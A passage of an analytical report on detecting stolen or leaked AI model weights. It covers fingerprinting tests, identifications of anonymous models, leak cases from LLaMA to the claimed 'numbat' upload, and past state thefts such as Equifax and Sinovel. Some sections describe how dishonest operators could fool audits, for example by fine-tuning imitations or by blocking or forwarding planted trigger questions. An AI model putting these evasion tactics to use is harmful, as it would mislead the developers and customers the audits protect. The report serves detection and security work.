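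Fang and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the instructions and settings of five models. In 30 tests of unchanged models, LLMmap raised 19 false alarms, MET raised 29, and their own test raised none. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but their results make it likely that some endpoints that failed the shadow API audit were running the advertised model with extra instructions.

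When Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, AgentProv reported a difference on two and MET on eight. The operators don't disclose their configurations, so outsiders can't tell which test was right. AgentProv could still help to trace a modified copy. Three Hermes models, each fine-tuned from a different open model, made tool choices closer to those of their own parents than to those of the other Hermes models. But the yes-or-no test reports a parent and its fine-tuned version as different, so a tester would have to look at the distances between the models' tool choices.

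### When a match misleads

A dishonest operator can imitate a fingerprint. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned weaker models at low cost so that they passed common tests as stronger ones and remained usable for ordinary work. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a limited adjustment can't make a weak model match a strong one on every input. But a customer's audit uses a limited number of questions, which are often predictable, so the imitation only has to work on questions like those.

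In one scenario, a service passes off a cheap model as a premium one so it can charge more. A developer searching for its stolen weights could mistake such a service for a thief. Someone might also arrange a false match to discredit a competitor, although none of these studies reports a case.

New questions make imitation harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed it on 12 new ones. A secret answer planted in a developer's model is even harder to imitate, but each check shows the operator the question that triggers it. The operator could then block that question or forward it to the genuine service. A developer would therefore benefit from planting many secret answers and using only a few on any one suspected service.

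### Unnamed models on OpenRouter

Companies sometimes release a new model on OpenRouter without saying who made it, to collect unbiased feedback. People publicly guessed who had made three such models released in 2026, and the makers later identified themselves, so the guesses can be checked.

An anonymous AI model called Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February. *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the early guesses about its identity. The evidence soon suggested that it came from Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Pony Alpha called itself GLM in some replies, wrote in a style similar to that of the GLM models, and appeared just when Zhipu was due to release GLM-5. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* says that Zhipu confirmed after five days that the model was its own.

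*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) used token counts to test the theory that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it, and services report the number of tokens because they charge per token. Different tokenizers divide unusual text differently, so the counts can reveal which tokenizer a service uses. They can't single out one model, because successive models from one company often share a tokenizer.

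Many observers misidentified Hunter Alpha, which appeared on 11 March. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reported that developers suspected it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Its stated knowledge cutoff, May 2025, was the same as that of DeepSeek's chatbot, and it matched rumours about V4's size and how much text V4 could take in. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought its style of reasoning was probably the strongest evidence. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, doubted the theory because Hunter Alpha handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models.

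Ozkul was right. On 18 March the phone and car maker Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro (RTHK, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'*, 2026). Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, had previously worked at DeepSeek. That might explain some of the resemblance, but Hunter Alpha's large size and common knowledge cutoff were weak evidence that it came from DeepSeek.

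Token counts can also mislead, as they did with the AI coding model Ox Alpha. It appeared on 20 August, and three days later no company had admitted to making it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). tbreak described a tokenizer analysis by the researcher Robert Lukoszko that pointed to Microsoft and ruled out the leading Chinese developers. On 24 August the research firm CTGT reported that Ox Alpha's token counts for eleven test strings, including Thai, Arabic and emoji, all matched those of Zhipu's GLM-5 series. Ox Alpha also returned the same unusual error message as models on Zhipu's servers. Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that the model was a new GLM, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

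These guesses were easier than identifying a stolen model would be. The observers could compare the unnamed models with earlier ones from the same companies, and each company eventually revealed the answer, which a thief has no reason to do. Token counts would still help in a search for stolen weights. A copied model depends on its original tokenizer, and replacing it would require retraining, so a service whose counts clearly don't match that tokenizer is probably not running the copy, unless it reports false counts. A match is weak evidence if many models use the same tokenizer.

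### A monitoring programme

A developer could combine these methods in a regular search of foreign services, but it would first have to find those services. Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026) counted more than 500 models and 80 providers on the OpenRouter platform in August 2026. Searching public code, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did, would turn up resellers. Cloud catalogues and app stores would supply more names, but staff would need to read the local languages and could easily miss a small company's product.

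Registration is likely to be slower than testing. Many Chinese services ask for a mainland Chinese phone number, and phone companies must check the identity of anyone who buys one. Others accept only local payment or block foreign internet addresses. Terms of use may forbid automated queries or attempts to study the model. The developer could ask for permission, but this would alert the operator. It could also hire a local firm, which would take on some of the legal risk. Registering under a false identity could break the law as well as the contract. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to respect a service's terms and limits, and a developer that followed this advice would have to leave some services untested.

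It makes sense for the developer to start with token-count queries, which are cheap and look innocuous. It would then send several hundred ordinary-looking questions to the services it hasn't ruled out, to test for an intrinsic fingerprint. It would use its planted secrets only on the few services that still look suspicious, then check its own records for forwarded questions. The developer should assume that the operator reads everything. For example, according to Hunter Alpha's page, the provider logged all prompts and replies.

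A service might send only some requests to the stolen copy. If a fraction f of requests reach it at random, the chance that at least one of n questions does so is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a service sends a random 5% of questions to the stolen copy, an auditor who asks 60 questions has about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The calculation doesn't apply if the operator chooses which customers reach the copy.

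Results also go out of date, because operators can change models without notice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers who rely on a shadow API repeat a short check daily or every few thousand requests. A programme covering many services could instead test each one monthly and after each announced update.

The table estimates what this would cost for 1,000 endpoints, assuming four updates a year and therefore 16 tests of each. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues recorded a price of $0.67 for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the 13 models they had just added. Wang and colleagues put 1,000 tool-choice queries at less than $1. Adding $0.67 and $1 gives $1.67 per test, which is probably an overestimate for most services. The number of paid accounts, their price and the staff costs are assumptions.

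| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 endpoints × 16 tests × $1.67 | $26,720 |
| Paid accounts | 200 accounts × $20 × 12 months | $48,000 |
| Staff | 3 people × $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | | $674,720 |

Queries make up only 4% of the total cost, so testing twice as often would cost little more if the staff could handle the results, but they may not be able to. At a 1% false-match rate, each round produces about ten false matches. If different endpoints match each time, the staff would have to investigate 160 a year. At two working days each, this would occupy more than one of the three people. They would have much less work if the same ten endpoints kept matching.

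For a large developer the sum is small, but it raises only the chance that somebody tests a copy that has already surfaced.

### Models out of reach

A model on a closed government network has no public address and no customers, so even much more frequent testing of public services wouldn't reach it.

Private company installations are almost as closed. A bank or an arms manufacturer can run a model on its own machines and let only its employees use it. Companies occasionally leave such systems open through carelessness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite an internet-wide study of publicly reachable language model servers, some of them insecurely configured. An outsider could in principle query a stolen copy on one of these servers, but doing so without permission may be illegal.

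Some models run inside products that never return free text. An invoice sorter, for example, may read a document and return one of six category codes. Most competent models would give the same code for nearly every invoice, so the codes would do little to identify the model. Tests based on which tools a model chooses don't solve this problem unless the tester can decide which tools the model sees, as a customer of an agent API often can.

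A company could also offer the stolen model only to selected customers and run a different model for everyone else. The developer would then find no match when testing the public service, because that service doesn't use the stolen model.

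## Case reports of AI models that surfaced

Only a few restricted models are publicly known to have surfaced. The two clear cases, LLaMA and miqu, were leaks, apparently by people who had received the files from the developer or its customer. In three other cases, somebody released a model that was built, or allegedly built, on another developer's openly available model. In November 2026 an uploader claimed to have leaked a model from Anthropic, but nobody has established where the files came from. None of these cases is known to be a theft by a state.

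### Published files

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a user named llamanon posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent, a way of sharing large files directly between users' computers. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says the torrent held the smallest and largest of LLaMA's four versions, with 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Several torrents were circulating by the time CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* appeared.

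The uploader had labelled the files as LLaMA, so nobody had to identify them. Meta did not deny the leak when a reporter asked about it for Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice that claimed ownership of LLaMA and demanded the removal of a repository that helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its copies, 403 in total.

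While downloading the torrent, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found a trace of the leaker outside the weights. One file contained a working link to Meta's servers, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser thought Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved person and could find the leaker by checking its list. Analytics India Magazine describes the trace as an identifier code included in the leaked model, but Presser's account is first-hand and more exact. Although such a link might reveal who passed the files on, it would not help anyone recognise a later copy, because the leaker could have deleted it without changing the model.

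Meta couldn't get the model back. It disabled the link within two hours of Presser publicising it, but he had copied all the files to another host about 90 minutes after starting work on a replacement. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights and what it had done to track their spread. By then, according to their letter, people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder.

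Once a model's weights are public, a fingerprint match also can't prove by itself that someone stole them from the developer's servers. If a company had stolen LLaMA from Meta's servers in January 2023 and used it in a product that April, a perfect test would have shown that the product ran LLaMA, but not that the company had stolen it, because by April anyone could download the files. A developer that finds its model in a foreign product therefore needs to know whether the same version had already leaked.

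A model from the French company Mistral leaked around 28 January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev posted files named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face. Somebody shared the link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, several clues pointed to Mistral. The model's page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some people also guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". But observers couldn't tell at first whether a customer or employee had leaked the model or Mistral had quietly released it as a publicity stunt.

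Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded about three days after the upload, in a post dated 31 January that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made that model by further training Meta's Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the company didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit.

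This is the only one of the cases in which the developer said the model carried a planted mark. Mensch did not say what the mark was, whether Mistral had tested for it, or whether it had helped to identify the customer. The mark could have helped if each customer had received a different one. For example, a developer could plant ten secret questions, each with two possible answers, and give each customer's copy a different combination of answers. That would distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 customers if later training erased none of the answers. But Mistral had only a few early customers and might have just asked them.

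Outsiders could not have confirmed miqu's origin by comparing weights, because they had the leaked file but not Mistral's original. They did have Llama 2, but a match with it would have shown only that miqu descended from a model that thousands of other people had also modified. The question was settled quickly because Mistral chose to confirm the origin, which was easy when the model was old and its results were flattering. The developer of a secret and dangerous model might prefer to say nothing.

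### Open models released under another name

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, and a third author, Mustafa Aljadery, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said it could be trained for under $500 and performed about as well as the leading commercial models, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. These claims attracted attention, and several people noticed that the model closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had released with researchers from Tsinghua University earlier that month. The GitHub user pzc163 described the similarities in a long post.

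Yicai Global reported that the models had the same structure and configuration file. TechNode (2024) adds that the code was nearly the same apart from some renamed variables, and that Llama3-V used ModelBest's tokenizer, including special symbols ModelBest had just invented. This showed that the students had reused someone else's software, but not that they had reused the weights, since anyone can train new weights in a published architecture. Caixin Global (2024) mentions an earlier dispute of that sort, in which programmers accused a company founded by Kai-Fu Lee of copying Meta's Llama architecture.

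Better evidence was that Llama3-V, like MiniCPM's model, could read a collection of ancient bamboo slips owned by Tsinghua, and misread the same characters in the same way. The slips carry writing from China's Warring States period, over 2,000 years ago. The MiniCPM researchers had spent months scanning them and labelling the characters one by one to train their model. In Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua says that the team never published this data.

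The bamboo slips worked much like a planted fingerprint, although nobody had intended them to. The training data was secret, the skill was rare, and independent training could not easily explain the shared mistakes. Distillation was also an unlikely explanation, since few people would think to ask a model about Warring States characters. Other developers may have similar accidental fingerprints in their unpublished training data. To use them, they would need to keep a record of the data and of their model's mistakes on it.

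Later evidence concerned the weights themselves. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a repost and not a strong source, says that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise with an average near zero. Somebody could produce that pattern by taking the original weights and adding a small random number to each. This is a poor disguise. If the noise is r times the typical size of a weight, the cosine similarity between the original and the altered copy is about

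1 / √(1 + r²)

With noise a tenth the size of the weights, the similarity is still 0.995. Noise three tenths their size lowers it only to 0.96, and much more noise would probably ruin the model. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3 and would share many weights anyway, so a careful comparison would focus on the parts that ModelBest had added or changed.

ModelBest announced the bamboo-slip result on 2 June, and its chief executive publicly accused the students the next day. Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), or on 4 June according to Caixin Global. The whole affair took less than a week. But both models were available to compare, because MiniCPM was open and the students had good reason to publicise their version. If they had offered Llama3-V only inside a product that didn't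 accept images, nobody could have tested it on bamboo slips.

A dispute a year later over models from two larger companies did not end the same way. At the end of June 2025, Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. In each layer of both models, the group measured how widely the weights in the parts that relate words to one another were spread around their average. It then compared how this spread changed from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

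Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim almost at once. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations of its own, and that Huawei had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. It also said the team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

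HonestAGI's correlation of 0.927 is better read as a reason to investigate than as proof. It compares a summary of a few dozen layers, not the billions of individual weights, and two series can correlate strongly just because both rise. In an invented example, the spread over four layers is 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 in one model and 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 2.9 in an unrelated one, and the correlation is 0.97. The 0.927 should be compared with the scores of unrelated models on the same measure, and Huawei's defenders argued that some of them score nearly as high.

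The claim that Huawei built its model on Qwen remains disputed even though both companies' files were public throughout, so access to the files does not guarantee an answer. Thorough modification, such as splitting a model into many specialised parts and training it further, can leave no simple correspondence between the original weights and the new ones. Huawei could have strengthened its case by letting an independent examiner see versions saved early in training. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers and improves gradually, while one built on Qwen would start with Qwen's weights and abilities. No such examination seems to have taken place.

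### A model inside a product

Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was based on another developer's model. A user who examined the software's requests soon noticed a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training.

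Cursor confirmed within about a day that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5. Staff said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. They conceded that the company should have mentioned the base at launch. Moonshot said Cursor had authorised access through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. The case therefore involved undisclosed use of an openly available model rather than theft.

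Cursor's use of Kimi is still the closest public example of a foreign model surfacing in a commercial product, and the evidence was a label that Cursor had neglected to change. A thief could avoid this mistake by renaming a file. Without the label, observers would have had to rely on the model's behaviour, which could have changed during the training that used three quarters of the computing. It is unclear whether the text-only laboratory tests would still have detected Kimi after that training.

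### The numbat upload

In November 2026, somebody published files named "numbat" and claimed they were an Anthropic model. The description said the model had about 14 trillion weights, but the hosting page showed 6.8 trillion. Observers said the upload was probably fake. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied that the files are its own, and no published test seems to have settled the question, so numbat should be counted as a claimed leak.

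The uploader said that the name had appeared in the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic accidentally released that code in March 2026, and anyone who had read it could have taken a name from it, so the name does not prove that the model came from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the release exposed around 500,000 lines of code but not the weights of any Claude model.

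The difference between 14 and 6.8 trillion is suspicious, but it could have an innocent cause. If each weight takes only four bits, an eight-bit byte holds two, so a site that counts bytes as weights would show half the true number. Twice 6.8 is 13.6, close to 14. This doesn't make the claim likely, because a forger can choose both numbers.

The size on a hosting page is easy to fake in any case. Files in a common format called safetensors begin with a header that lists the dimensions of each block of numbers. Hugging Face works out a model's size from the headers and doesn't look at the numbers themselves, according to the description of *vacuum-16t*, an upload that somebody made to show this. Its headers declare 3,841 square blocks with 65,536 numbers on each side, which comes to

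3,841 × 65,536² ≈ 16.5 trillion

The blocks contain nothing useful, but the page ranked it among the largest models on the site.

Outsiders can learn more from the weights than from the headers. They should read the weights as plain data rather than run the software in the upload, which is of unknown origin and could be malicious.

One check is whether anybody has trained the uploaded model. A large square matrix of independent random numbers stretches any input by at most about 2σ√n, where n is the length of a side and σ is the typical size of a number. With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.02, the limit is about 4. Training usually creates patterns that stretch some inputs far more. If every large matrix in an upload stayed within its limit, the files would almost certainly be worthless.

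People who doubted numbat also pointed out that some of its values matched the output of a random number generator. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because trained models can retain some of their initial random values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published the same month, used such leftovers to work out which chips had created the initial weights of several well-known Chinese models. These leftovers include rows of numbers for words or symbols that never appeared in the training text, which training therefore left unchanged.

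*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that investigators selected 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reproduced 445 of them bit for bit on an Nvidia B300 chip. Another 16 rows correlated strongly with the calculated values, and training had partly changed the other eight. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, all 13 surviving rows matched. Both models work and are widely used, so a few random-looking rows don't show that a model is fake. If nearly every row in an upload matched a random generator's output, that would suggest a fake.

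The same leftover values might help a developer recognise its own model. A developer that has kept the initial values, or the settings that generated them, can look for identical rows in a suspect file. It would need to rule out coincidence, because two developers could share some values if they used the same generator with the same starting number and a similar layout. Further training might also overwrite the rows, and the method requires access to the file.

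An outsider could also check, without Anthropic's help, whether the uploader had built numbat from existing open models, for example by repeating layers or joining several models. A match with an open model's weights would explain where the material came from. Another easy test would be to compare numbat's tokenizer with the token counts that Anthropic's service reports for unusual strings. A mismatch would be evidence against the claim, but not decisive, since a new model may have a new tokenizer.

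Running the model would be too expensive for most hobbyists but not for a well-funded laboratory. At four bits each, its 14 trillion weights occupy 7 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of 25 Nvidia B300 chips and leave almost no room for the calculations. If the model ran and performed far better than any open model, the claim would become much more credible, but outsiders still wouldn't know whose frontier model had leaked.

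Anthropic could settle the question for itself in minutes. If the files were unchanged copies, their hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) would match those in its records. If somebody had converted the files to another format, the hashes would differ, but Anthropic could still compare the weights directly. It could also ask the model any secret questions it had planted. Outsiders can't do any of this because they have neither the original weights nor the secrets.

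Outsiders would then depend on what the company chose to say. They could infer little from silence, because a company might ignore a fake so that its later refusals to comment wouldn't look like admissions, and it might ignore a real leak to avoid drawing attention to the files. A copyright notice like Meta's would be better evidence, since a company has little reason to claim ownership of fake weights. Outsiders couldn't verify a denial unless Anthropic let an independent examiner compare the files with its own weights.

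### The cases compared

The times in the table run from the day the model appeared in public, not from the day it left its owner.

| Case and route | How the model left its owner | Who noticed | What settled it | Time | Role of a planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023: published files | Probably through an approved recipient, who posted it on 4chan | Everyone, since the uploader named it | Meta's copyright notice | Under three weeks | None known; the leaker's download link was a separate trace |
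| miqu, 2024: published files | A customer's employee leaked it | Users of Hugging Face, 4chan and X | Confirmation by Mistral's chief executive | About three days | Mistral had watermarked it, but no known role |
| Llama3-V, 2024: another name | The original, MiniCPM, was openly available | Outside developers | Shared mistakes on unpublished data, then an apology | Five or six days | None; the unpublished data did a similar job by accident |
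| Pangu Pro, 2025: another name | Qwen was openly available; Huawei denies using its weights | HonestAGI, an anonymous group | Nothing so far | Accusation within days; still disputed | None known |
| Composer 2, 2026: product | Kimi K2.5 was openly available, and Cursor had authorised access | A user of the product | A model name, then Cursor's confirmation | About a day | None known |
| numbat, 2026: claimed leak | Nobody has shown that it came from Anthropic | The uploader announced it | Nothing so far | Unresolved | Only Anthropic could test for one |

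The four settled cases each ended with an admission or claim by the company or people responsible for one of the models. Technical evidence played a large part only in the Llama3-V case. No planted fingerprint is known to have identified any of these models, but in most cases there was little opportunity for one to do so. Meta's model appeared under its own name, and the Cursor user could read the base model's name in the software's requests.

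How quickly people recognised these models is also a poor guide to how quickly anyone would recognise a stolen model in ordinary use. Each of these models attracted wide attention, either because the uploader advertised it or because its makers claimed impressive results. Far fewer people would examine an average model in a regional company's customer-service software.

### The selection effect

All these cases are known because a model surfaced. The table can't include stolen models that have stayed on closed networks, however many there are. Because of this selection effect, the cases can't show what share of stolen models surface.

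Let N be the number of restricted models whose weights have escaped, and s the share of them that have surfaced and been recognised. The number of known cases is

K = N × s

LLaMA and miqu are the two clear cases here, so K = 2. That count is equally compatible with two escapes that both surfaced (N = 2, s = 100%), 20 escapes of which one in ten surfaced, or 200 escapes of which one in a hundred surfaced. Finding two more cases would double the estimate of N × s but would not determine N or s separately.

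The known cases also differ in motive from the thefts that matter most here. LLaMA's leaker wanted to share it, and the makers of Llama3-V and Composer 2 wanted users. An intelligence service that spent millions of dollars on getting a model would want to keep it hidden. Even if we had a complete list of leaks by hobbyists and customers, we could infer little from the share that surfaced about whether copies held by states would surface.

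The cases also don't show how long a copy stays hidden before it surfaces. Mensch said that Mistral finished the main training of the leaked model on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The customer could therefore have had a copy for up to four months before the upload. The three days in the table are only the time Mistral took to respond once the files were public.

To estimate s, researchers would need a list of thefts compiled without regard to whether the models later surfaced. They could build it from developers' records of break-ins and from criminal charges, then follow each stolen model and count how many surfaced. No such public list seems to exist for frontier weights.

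Two incomplete lists might be enough if they were independent. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they catch and mark some, return them, and see how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Here, the developers' own investigations might reveal A thefts, while B stolen models surface in public, with C cases on both lists. The estimated total is

N ≈ A × B / C

If the developers' list had ten thefts, four stolen models had surfaced, and two cases were in both groups, the estimate would be 10 × 4 / 2 = 20 thefts, of which a fifth surfaced. Nobody could do this calculation with real numbers today because the developers' list isn't public.

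The estimate of hidden thefts would probably be too low even with both lists. It assumes that thefts the developer detects are no more likely to surface than thefts it misses. But a careless thief is more likely both to set off an alarm and to let the copy out, while a skilled intelligence service would avoid both. The two lists would then overlap more than the formula assumes, which would lower the estimate. A service that never triggered an alarm and never exposed its copy would be missing from both lists, and no calculation based on them could detect it.

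## Historical records of other secrets stolen by states

Indictments, testimony and security firms' reports describe in detail some earlier thefts of commercial and military secrets by states. These records help to show how long a stolen secret stays out of its owner's sight and what brings it into view, which the AI cases leave open.

The records can't show how often stolen secrets become visible, because nobody knows how many thefts went undetected. The selection effect in the AI cases applies here too. Governments also keep quiet about some thefts they do detect. In a February 2020 speech, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr said that the US Justice Department doesn't normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers who operate abroad, but makes exceptions for offences such as stealing trade secrets to help companies and taking civilians'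 personal data in bulk. American court records therefore contain more of those thefts than of ordinary espionage.

### Personal records that never went on sale

Equifax is a credit reporting company that holds identity and financial records on most American adults. In 2017, intruders entered its network through a flaw in the software behind its online dispute page. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* alleges that they ran about 9,000 database queries, collected the names, birth dates and social security numbers of some 145 million people, and compressed and split up the results before sending them abroad. It also alleges that they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Charges Four Chinese Nationals in Equifax Data Breach*,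 a law firm's summary, dates the alleged conspiracy from 13 May to 30 July.

Equifax announced the breach that September, but the stolen records did not turn up. In February 2019, 17 months after the announcement (Threatpost), the broadcaster CNBC contacted eight experts who follow the trade in stolen data. PYMNTS reported that none of them knew where the records were, and that the records had not appeared on any of the hundreds of underground sites that sell such data. Equifax's head of information security also said that the company had found no sign that anyone had disclosed, used or sold the data (The Block's *Equifax’s stolen data has not been used for quick monetary gains*).

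Several of the experts concluded that the thief was probably a government. A criminal gang should have sold the records by then, because stolen identity data loses value to fraudsters as it ages, whereas an intelligence service would have no reason to sell. The absence of a sale can be strong evidence. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of gangs but only 2% of intelligence services would have offered the data for sale within 17 months, the absence of a sale is about ten times as likely (0.98 / 0.10) with an intelligence service as with a gang.

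A developer that knew someone had stolen its weights could reason in the same way about who had them. But the argument only works if the developer knows about the theft. Otherwise, the absence of a copy from the market could also mean that nobody has stolen anything.

US prosecutors charged four Chinese army officers in February 2020, two and a half years after the theft of Equifax's data. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Four Chinese Military Hackers in Huge Equifax Data Breach* (2020) reported that China's foreign ministry denied the allegations. No court has tried the officers. Attorney General William Barr said the investigation relied heavily on Equifax's cooperation. According to a news report republished by Brewminate, the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said he still had no indication that anyone had used the data. Barr suggested that China could use it to develop AI tools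 or to choose targets for its spies. An intelligence service could do both on its own computers without showing any records to outsiders.

In a theft disclosed in June 2015, intruders took the records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. The records included files from background checks, in which federal employees and applicants had to list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. The intruders seem to have copied most of the background files in the summer of 2014, roughly nine months before the agency noticed. Those files aren't known to have gone on sale either. Barr attributed this theft to China too, in one line of his speech, but no indictment comparable to the Equifax one seems to have followed.

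In both cases the victim learned of the theft from activity on its own network, not from the stolen records. A mark planted in the records would probably not have helped. Owners of customer databases sometimes add an invented person with an email address that appears nowhere else, so that any message to that address reveals a leak. This catches a thief who sells the list to advertisers or fraudsters, but it wouldn't catch an intelligence service that searches the list for officials with large debts and approaches a few of them, because the invented person would never get a message.

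Of all the stolen things described here, these records most resemble model weights, because a thief can copy them without disturbing the original and then use them indefinitely in a locked building. A birth date is as useful to a spy after 20 years as on the first day, so whoever holds the Equifax data can wait. But frontier models are soon outdated, which gives a thief a reason to use stolen weights early, though not necessarily where anyone can see.

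### Stolen software in wind turbines

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, supplied the control systems for wind turbines made by Sinovel, a manufacturer in Beijing. Sinovel had ties to the Chinese state but was not an arm of it. AMSC's general counsel, John W. Powell, told the US Sentencing Commission that a state-owned company held about a fifth of Sinovel's shares (*Testimony of John W. Powell*, 2013). A company like Sinovel might one day run a stolen model. The theft case also has an unusually complete record because it went through a full trial.

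AMSC had expected attempts at theft. According to the Bloomberg report *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012), the company kept its source code in Austria on a server that could not be reached from the internet. Sinovel got around this by recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes the indictment's dates. On 26 February 2011 a Sinovel manager emailed Karabasevic a contract worth about $1.7 million, and on 7 March Karabasevic copied the source code over the internet from another AMSC computer, in Wisconsin. On 2 June the manager wrote to him from a wind farm in Gansu that the new software had been tested successfully on 21 turbines.

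AMSC discovered the theft by accident. It had been testing new software on a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert, and the software should have shut the turbine down when the test ended. The blades kept turning, so three technicians climbed the tower in June to look for the fault. They couldn't find it and sent a copy of the software to Austria, where their colleagues found that the turbine was running an altered version and that Sinovel had the source code. AMSC's chief executive was told on 15 June, 100 days after Karabasevic copied the code and 13 days after the manager's message from Gansu.

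The technicians had what this report calls file access. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the machine code that a device runs. Powell testified that the use of stolen source code is hard to prove, but that a victim can extract the machine code from a device and compare it with its own. A stolen model is easier to compare in one respect, because the thief runs the stolen weights themselves, unless the thief has altered them.

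Sinovel had been buying AMSC's software for years, so finding it in a Sinovel turbine did not prove theft. The evidence was that the software contained changes Sinovel should not have been able to make. Similarly, if a developer licenses its weights to hosting companies, a fingerprint match on a foreign server would not by itself prove theft, because the server might belong to a licensee.

The software also did not show who had taken it. AMSC narrowed the suspects to three employees in Austria. Log files showed that somebody had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June, when two of the three were not in China. Karabasevic had also been reading his company email from Chinese addresses near Sinovel's sites. Investigators then recovered hundreds of messages from his laptop and found his contract in a locked closet in Beijing. He confessed, and an Austrian court sent him to prison.

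Once AMSC knew what to look for, it found evidence of an earlier theft. In July its investigators opened a turbine at another site and found that somebody had replaced AMSC's power converter with a nearly identical one from a company linked to Sinovel. The replacement ran a version of AMSC's software that Sinovel had obtained the year before and decrypted. AMSC had missed this theft for at least several months, and perhaps more than a year, although its staff regularly serviced Sinovel's turbines. By July, according to AMSC's court filings, the code that Karabasevic had stolen was in more than 1,000 machines.

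On 25 October 2011, more than four months after the discovery in the Gobi and a month after AMSC sued in China, Sinovel copied the stolen software into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts. AMSC counted four such turbines in three Massachusetts towns and helped law enforcement check them (AMSC, 2013). The turbines' builders and operators cooperated with the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*.

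AMSC already knew about the theft, but these four turbines put a copy where American investigators could examine it. AMSC complained in 2013 that the Chinese police had apparently not begun to investigate. A developer that recognised its model on a server abroad might also need a copy, or a cooperative customer, in a country whose courts would act.

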